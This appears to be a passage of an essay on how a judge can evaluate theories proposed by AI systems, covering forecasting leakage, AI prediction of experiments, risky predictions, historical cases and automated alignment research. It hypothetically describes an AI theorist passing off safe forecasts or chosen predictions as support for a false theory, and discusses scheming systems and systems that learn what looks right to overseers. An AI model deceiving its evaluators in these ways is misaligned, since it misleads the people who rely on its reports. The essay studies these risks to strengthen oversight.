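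Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still forecast questions settled before their cutoffs better than questions settled afterwards, and the instruction removed only 48% of that difference. Models trained to reason mentioned later facts in their written reasoning in only about 1% of cases, but they showed a larger remaining difference than the other models. A judge therefore cannot rule out leakage by reading an AI theorist's account of how it reached its predictions.

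### How much can a leak distort the evidence?

Some of the difference that Li and colleagues measured may not come from leakage. Models know more about the months close to their cutoff, which helps them forecast even when they haven't seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have seen an answer. Four still did noticeably better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that one cannot separate leakage from recent knowledge and skill using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions one collects.

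Li and colleagues have better evidence from questions settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. The two models scored about equally on later questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained on three more months of background news, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

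Zhang and Stadie therefore measured leakage that they had introduced themselves. They trained two copies of one model on the same additional text, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's did not. The first copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question, from about 0.01 on the Brier scale with one document to 0.063 with 64.

They also worked out which questions a leak affects most. Suppose a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true answer. The remaining squared error is

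error with the leak = (1 − w)² × honest error

For example, if an event happens and the honest forecast was 20%, the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.4² = 0.16. The saving is largest where the honest forecast is furthest from the truth. In the experiment with the two copies, it was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth, although less than the formula predicts. So a leak helps a theorist most with surprising results, which are also the ones a judge would reward most.

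Zhang and Stadie looked for leakage in released models by searching for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since performance should decline gradually without leakage. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with forecasts that related models had made before the answers existed. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it. Only 60 questions fell in the earlier period, and the estimate depends on the published cutoff being accurate to within about a month. They found no significant leakage in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged, but their tests could have missed smaller leaks.

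### Sealed data and models of the past

A judge can avoid much of this trouble without waiting for a new experiment if a laboratory has already collected data and releases them only after the AI has committed to its predictions. Such data are as good as an unrun experiment only if nobody has described them in a talk, an abstract or a grant report that the AI could have read. An experiment run after the predictions can have the same problem, because its research plan may report the results of a small pilot study, which the full experiment may simply repeat.

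Another option is to build an AI that has no information from after a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed modern traces such as web addresses and the notes that libraries add to scanned books. To train the model to follow instructions without using answers written by a modern model, they built its example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents. These steps are necessary because later information can slip in. They report that another team's model with a cutoff of 1930 could name the American president in 1936.

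A model trained only on text up to 1913 has not been exposed to Einstein's final equations or the results of the 1919 eclipse. In principle, the probability it assigns to the doubled bending of starlight could give a meaning to Howson's idea of the probability a scientist would have assigned had she not known the result. Glymour's difficulty about dates would remain, because someone would have to choose the cutoff. The model also answered only 43% of a set of easy school-science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, so a low probability for a result might show only that it is bad at physics.

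Economists have built similar models for more recent dates. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that knowledge of the future had a fairly modest effect in its finance test, but cautioned that the effect varies by model and application. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained only on text up to 1999 and acknowledges that restricting the training data this way makes a model weaker than other models of its time. It proposes using these models to measure leakage conservatively. They are less suitable for estimating what a leading AI theorist could have foreseen, because such a theorist could usually have foreseen much more than they could.

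### Can the AI foresee the result?

Even if nothing has leaked, an AI may be able to predict an experiment from its general knowledge of the field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested this with BrainBench, a set of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each in two versions, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Neuroscientists had to choose the real version. The researchers counted a language model as choosing whichever version's text it predicted better. The models did better than the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. Models were more likely to be right when they were confident, so a model that could choose which predictions to make could choose safe ones.

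Choosing between two findings, as BrainBench requires, is easier than predicting one unaided. Scientists write the rest of an abstract knowing how the study came out, so the text may also contain hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards did very well on BrainBench too, and concluded that language models learn patterns whether or not the input is structured like human language. A system can learn which findings are typical of a field without a correct theory of why they occur.

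*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. It also reports that models predict the results of economic field experiments less well when the experiments involve gender, ethnicity or social norms. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual answers from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predicted answers matched the pattern of people's answers 26% better than those of the same model without the training. Developers can therefore improve an AI theorist's predictions by training it on old experiments, without improving its theories.

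#### Economic trials

The most useful recent evidence on unpublished results is Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often publicly register a description of a trial before they know the results. Vivalt gave these descriptions to several models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only trials whose results became public after the model's cutoff, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in her sample, though they flagged some for trials she had excluded because earlier findings were public. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

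The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is less than one point on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Forecast for the same trials | Typical (median) error | Average squared error |
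|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect | not reported | 0.040 |

Many economic trials find small effects, so a forecast of no effect is often close. Astra's squared error was a little over half that of a no-effect forecast. Some of Astra's remaining error came from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. Vivalt had no human forecasts for the same questions, so the study doesn't show that Astra knows more than an economist.

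An AI that is good at forecasting experiments could use that skill to make a false theory look successful. Suppose it claims that cash grants keep children in school because parents who receive them feel that the government is watching. It reads the plan for a new trial, uses what it knows of earlier trials to forecast a slight rise in enrolment, and presents that forecast as a prediction of its theory. Nobody has seen the result yet, but the AI would have made the same forecast without the theory.

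#### Machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models on experiments that AI systems had designed. The systems proposed 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares, and then carried them out. The researchers asked for some changes intended to improve a program and others intended to make it worse. For each change, the five models saw the task, the existing program with its score, and the proposed code, and predicted the new score. The researchers analysed 269 of the changes.

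| Model | Direction predicted correctly | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 13% |

The study had no human comparison group either. But the first column shows how safe a prediction can be even when nobody has run the experiment. Suppose Opus proposes a false theory of how such programs work and presents, as consequences of the theory, the directions of five changes that it predicted by other means. If it is right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, all five predictions come true with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. A judge who thought each change equally likely to go either way would use a ratio of 32 and raise the theory's probability from 1% to about 24%, when the correct figure is less than 3%.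 If Opus can tell which of its forecasts are most reliable and offers only those, even 2.7 is too high.

The AI forecasts were much better on some tasks than others, though. Opus explained 94% of the variation on classifying toxic comments but only 39% on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81% down to 2%. All five models also underestimated large changes. When the real improvement was two units, Opus typically predicted about 1.2. An AI theorist whose theory implies the full size of a large effect therefore takes more risk than one that predicts only its direction. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were. This is mildly encouraging for a judge who relies on other models' forecasts, but a judge relying on the weaker models would have thought many results much less foreseeable than they were to Opus.

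### A system that checks its theories against later papers

The theory-generating system described earlier, in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, relied on later results in this way. Its developers used a model with a cutoff of June 2024, for some theories gave it papers published up to June 2025, and compared the theories' predictions with papers from July to December 2025. The theories were about artificial intelligence and language processing, where many papers are free to download.

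A later paper counted as a test of a prediction only if it reported a comparison that a language model had specified beforehand. If three papers supported a prediction and one contradicted it, the prediction scored 0.75. A law's score was the average of its predictions' scores, leaving out predictions that no paper had tested. The developers checked 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers.

| How the system produced its laws | Predictions supported, where tested | Laws with any test | Predictions with any test | The system's own estimate that its laws would hold |
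|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming for accuracy, from the model's memory | 88% | 45% | 20% | 79% |
| Aiming for accuracy, with papers to read | 90% | 51% | 24% | 83% |
| Aiming for novelty, from the model's memory | 34% | 4% | 1% | 67% |
| Aiming for novelty, with papers to read | 61% | 16% | 6% | 76% |

The laws written for accuracy did very well, but the model did almost as well from memory as with the papers, and it rated most of the laws as likely to hold. The results came after the theories, but predicting them was not much of a risk for the system. Journals also prefer positive results, as the developers acknowledge. A prediction that a new technique will help is therefore likely to match the published papers, because researchers seldom publish the cases in which it didn't.

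The novel laws were riskier than the system estimated in both conditions. But later papers tested so few of them that we can conclude little about most. The 34% in the third row is based on only 34 of about 800 laws. A judge who waits for other scientists to happen to test an unusual theory will usually learn nothing, so he has to commission experiments.

The developers also did not measure how often such predictions would succeed if the laws were false. Researchers could estimate this by giving a blind forecaster each prediction without its law. They could also generate laws they know to be false, put them through the same procedure, and measure what share of the resulting predictions the papers support.

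### Choosing among experiments that nobody has run

The judge learns the most from an unrun experiment when the theory makes a definite prediction and forecasters who don't know the theory are unsure of the result. Suppose an AI proposes that a root fungus is killing the oaks in a wood, and the forester gives this a 20% chance. He can run one experiment next summer. Several well-informed models that have not been shown the theory estimate the chance of each result it predicts, and he uses their average as the baseline.

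| Predicted result next summer | Probability if the theory is true | Blind forecast | Likelihood ratio if it occurs | Theory's probability if it occurs | Theory's probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the oaks that die have the fungus in their roots | 95% | 93% | 1.02 | 20% | 15% |
| More oaks die than last summer | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 22% | 18% |
| Sick oaks treated with fungicide survive more often than untreated ones | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
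| At least nine in ten treated oaks survive, and fewer than half of the others | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% | 8% |

The forester believes the fungus is rare, so if he relied on his own surprise, he would choose the first experiment. The blind forecasts show that he would learn almost nothing from it, because nearly every oak carries the fungus and the models already predict this. Counting the deaths would be hardly more useful, because the models' forecasts of the number are very uncertain, but so is the theory's prediction.

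The fungicide trial is the best choice. A success would be stronger evidence if the AI predicted the numbers as well as the direction, but the forester should ask for them only if the theory implies them. If the AI adds numbers just to satisfy him, a failure would count against the numbers, not the fungus theory.

He should also give the forecasters the full plan of each experiment. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when research plans were longer. If the forecasters see only a sentence about the trial, they may be unsure of a result that the AI considers almost certain because it has read the whole plan.

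## What do successful risky predictions leave open?

Suppose the forester runs the fungicide trial and gets the numbers the AI predicted. He is right to raise his probability for the root-fungus theory from 20% to 64%, but the theory may still be false. Perhaps the fungus in the roots is harmless, and the fungicide worked by killing a second fungus that beetles carry from tree to tree.

If a false rival implies the same results as the theory, further successes do little to separate them. Suppose the theory and the rival each start with a probability of 1%, and on every other possibility each of five predictions has an independent 20% chance of coming true. If the theory is false, the first prediction has about a 21% chance. Each success then makes the rival more likely relative to the other possibilities, so the later predictions are less risky. If the theory is false, their chances, given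 the earlier successes, are 24%, 36%, 65% and 89%. After all five successes, the theory and its rival each have a probability of about 49%. Without the rival, the theory would have reached 97%.

### False theories that predicted new facts

Philosophers have found several such cases in the history of astronomy. In the second century AD, Ptolemy explained the planets' motions with the earth at rest. In his model, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels round a much larger circle surrounding the earth. This accounts for Mars sometimes reversing its eastward drift among the stars for some weeks. The backward loops alone would fit either direction of travel round the small circle, so Ptolemy used the changes in Mars's speed to choose one.

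Ptolemy's hypotheses implied that Mars comes nearest to the earth while it is moving backwards across the sky, so it should look brightest then, and it does. Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that his astronomy made several successful novel predictions like this one from hypotheses that later theories did not keep, even approximately.

But anyone could have watched Mars brighten, so this prediction may not have been much of a risk for Ptolemy, even if he did not use the fact to build his model. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, add a stricter example. The large circle in Ptolemy's model is off-centre, so Mars should also be brighter at some of its close approaches than at others. They hold that the naked eye cannot detect this difference. If they are right, Ptolemy cannot have known of it.

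Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, takes an example from Johannes Kepler. Kepler thought that planets stop unless something pushes them, and that the sun, which he regarded as divine, pushes them around with rays that turn as it turns. He concluded that the sun spins in the direction the planets travel, along the plane of the earth's orbit, and faster than any planet orbits it. He published this in 1609. In 1611 and 1612, Johannes Fabricius and Galileo saw spots moving across the sun and inferred that it spins.

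No such rays exist. The sun and the planets turn the same way because they formed from one rotating cloud of gas. Some of Kepler's predictions were not very bold, since a spinning sun has an even chance of turning the same way as the planets. But he worked them out before anyone had the evidence.

Lyons's other main example is the discovery of Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain why Uranus strayed from its expected path. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune less than a degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted, although Le Verrier and Adams were both badly wrong about the planet itself.

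| | Le Verrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the sun (earth's distance = 1) | 36.2 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Mass (earth's mass = 1) | 35.7 | 50 | about 17 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Years to go round the sun | about 217 | about 227 | about 164 |
| Error in direction when Galle found it | 0.9° | 2.5° | |

### Which part of the theory earned the success?

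Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan challenged them with a list of successful theories that we now think are false. In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied with a narrower claim, that a theory's success is a reason to believe only the parts of the theory that produced it.

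This reply works fairly well for Neptune. A planet's pull on Uranus at closest approach depends on its mass divided by the square of the gap between them. If we use average distances, Le Verrier's planet would have pulled about 85% as hard as Neptune does, and Adams's about 105%. Both predicted planets were too heavy and too far away, and these errors nearly cancelled. The discovery supported the claim that something in that direction was pulling about that hard. The distance needed a separate check, and Sears Cooke Walker made that possible by identifying the planet in old observations by an astronomer who had recorded it without realising what it was.

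Kepler's case is harder for the realist. One can derive the sun's spin without assuming that the sun is divine, but not without assuming the rays, which don't exist. Díez and colleagues used Kepler's later astronomy to derive Ptolemy's predictions of Mars's position, including the size of his errors. They then looked for a part of Ptolemy's theory that Kepler had kept and that was enough to yield the predictions, but concluded that all the ways they tried of identifying one fail. Some realists say that a theory's structure survives, but Díez and colleagues think no existing notion of structure works here. *Structural realism versus deployment realism* concludes that the historical cases threaten that view too.

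Psillos proposed a test for which parts of a theory deserve belief. Roughly, a part deserves credit for a successful prediction if the rest of the theory cannot yield the prediction and no other available hypothesis could replace the part without being contrived. Lyons objects that whether a replacement was available has nothing to do with how the scientist reached the prediction. He would credit everything that led to it, including mystical beliefs and mistaken calculations.

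Psillos's question is more useful to a judge, who is deciding what to believe rather than how to share out credit. If a claim can be replaced by another that yields the same prediction, the prediction's success cannot rule out the replacement. For each prediction, the judge can ask the theorist which of her claims it needs, and ask someone else to try to derive it without them. If no successful prediction needed a particular claim, the successes give him little reason to believe that claim.

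Lyons treats each false theory with a novel success as a refutation of the realist's hypothesis. A judge who works with probabilities can tolerate exceptions, but he would like to know how often a theory that passes risky tests turns out to be false. He cannot estimate this rate from these cases, because philosophers chose them because they seemed to count against realism.

### Is a theory that predicts well good enough?

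An instrumentalist would say the judge is asking for too much. On this view, a theory is a tool for predicting observations, and it does not matter whether the things it describes exist. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a related view, that observation can justify believing only what a theory implies about observable things.

This is enough for some purposes. Suppose the forester wants to know which oaks will die first, so that he can close the paths beneath them. The fungus theory and the beetle theory both predict that the oaks in the damp hollow will die first, so he can rely on either to keep walkers safe. But if he wants to save the trees, he needs to know which theory is true to choose between a fungicide and an insecticide.

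A good record also doesn't guarantee good predictions later. Lyons (2003) pointed out that a theory can be successful without being right about everything observable. Le Verrier's planet, for example, would have taken about 217 years to go round the sun, so by 1946 it would have been roughly 60° away from Neptune. Astronomers who judged his orbit only by where Galle had pointed the telescope could not have foreseen this.

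### Where the tests stop

Judges often test a theory in one setting and then use it in another where they can't test it. Suppose the forester wants to ship timber to an island he cannot visit. The botanist's theory of the disease has passed five risky tests in his own wood, and she adds that the fungus cannot live in the island's soil. A second version of the theory differs only in holding that the fungus thrives there. Both versions imply the same results in his wood, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 after 500 tests there.

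Requiring predictions that are risky for the theorist doesn't help with this. She may not have known how the five tests would come out but still have known that the forester would never see the island, so if she wants the timber sold, she can add whichever claim about the soil suits her. In much the same way, Garbo's accurate reports made his false one about the Pas de Calais more believable.

The forester can ask whether any successful prediction depended on the claim about the soil, and here none did. He could also ask the botanist to commit to predictions for both places before she learns which place he can check. If she makes 100 claims about the island, 20 of them false, and a visitor later checks five at random, the visitor has a 68% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, which may be all she needs, the chance is 5%.

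### Claims that nobody can test

Some theories have no feasible test, either because their consequences lie decades ahead or because the experiment could cause the disaster the theory is about. For example, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, cannot safely find out whether a very capable system would turn against its developers by giving it the opportunity.

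The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued in 2025 for using AI systems to do much of this research, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science seldom has such a number, but scientists can run experiments and check proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no result settles the matter. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

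Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing the experimental part of alignment research to AI systems, because people have a good record of evaluating work in fields like biology and physics. He worries more about the conceptual part, where experts keep disagreeing.

One commenter replied that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual insight. The commenter had found two measurements of how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, one of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The numbers probably differed because one experiment had measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, not how fast the cells reabsorb it.

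Carlsmith answered that if an AI proposed this explanation, scientists could probably test it. His answer relies on the idea that checking a claim is often easier than producing it, so people can reward an AI for insights they could not have had themselves. The commenter doubted that this is enough. A researcher can usually check whether a paper has missed an idea that the AI names, but she can't check the AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that AI developers face much the same difficulty when they ask a model for a more efficient design, because they can verify that a design is better than the old one without knowing what else the model might have suggested. He assumed, though, that the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas.

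A judge cannot make that assumption when the theorist chooses which predictions to present. He can check each one, but not her assurance that the theory has no awkward consequences.

#### The argument about automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this research could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. In the plan they criticise, which resembles Carlsmith's, AI agents help assess the safety of the next, more capable generation, which then helps assess the one after that. Each assessment estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

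Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much evidence these results provide about the system that matters. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that training AI agents on human approval will therefore pass the flaws on to the agents.

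They also think the errors will be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, and some mistakes will be unlike any a person would make. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Physicists believed that an ether carried light until experiment and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. But if researchers wrongly judge an AI system safe, they may discover the error only after releasing the system.

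Even correct results can mislead when researchers combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate the next system is not scheming and all rest on one assumption about how such systems work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers put the chance that the system is scheming at 20%. If the assumption is right, a scheming system would produce each paper's reassuring result with probability 1/3, and a safe one would always produce it. If the assumption is wrong, both kinds of system would always produce it.

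Researchers who ignored the assumption would multiply ten ratios of 3, get about 59,000, and put the chance of scheming at about 0.0004%. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, the combined ratio is only about 10 and the chance of scheming is 2.4%. Another hundred papers of the same kind would leave that chance at about 2.4%, and only evidence that does not depend on the assumption would lower it further.

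One reply is that human researchers also make shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that AI systems will make the problem worse. Carlsmith would reply that AI systems can first do experimental work, including experiments on how to supervise them better. Researchers could train a system on problems people can check, test it on somewhat harder ones, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems nobody can check. One of his commenters objected that the system might be learning what looks right to people, in which case it would pass every check they can make but could still fail on the problems they can't check.

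Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on problems with known answers, such as questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research finished after a model's knowledge cutoff. Either kind of test shows whether a method helps people who know less than the system. One could test AI debate this way, though Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions can't yet combine correlated evidence.

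Risky predictions can also help test theories of how training shapes an AI system's goals. Such a theory should imply something about how the next model will behave where it is safe to watch, and a failed prediction would count against the theory. A successful one would still leave open how the model will behave where it could do serious harm. The replies therefore don't seem to answer Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, although nobody knows how large the resulting errors would be.

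### What strictness costs

A judge who insists on risky predictions will also reject true theories, especially those from an honest AI that already knows most of the relevant facts.

The judge should at least not count the lack of a risky test as a failure. If he gave a theory a 60% probability and it makes only safe predictions, its probability is still about 60% when they succeed, and he has to decide whether that is enough.

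Suppose an AI brings the judge 100 theories, of which 60 are true, but only 12 of the true ones have a feasible risky test. If he accepts only theories that pass such a test, and no false theory passes, he rejects 48 true theories and 40 false ones. Accepting those 88 as well would be better if the harm from accepting a false theory is less than 48 ÷ 40 = 1.2 times the benefit of accepting a true one. If the AI instead tends to bring theories that merely look good, perhaps only ten of the 100 are true, and two of those have a risky test. Accepting the other 98 would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a false theory is less than 8 ÷ 90, or about 0.09, times the benefit of a true one.

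A strict judge will therefore reject many true theories from an AI he has good reason to trust, but few from one whose theories are mostly false. How strict he should be also depends on what he means to do with the theory. If he is choosing which experiment to fund next, a false theory does little harm, and he will soon discover the mistake. If he is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system because a theory implies that it is safe, a mistake might do 1,000 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. He would then need to be more than 99.9% sure, and should be willing to reject many true theories to avoid accepting a false one. The forester's choice is easier, because he can treat ten oaks and wait a year.
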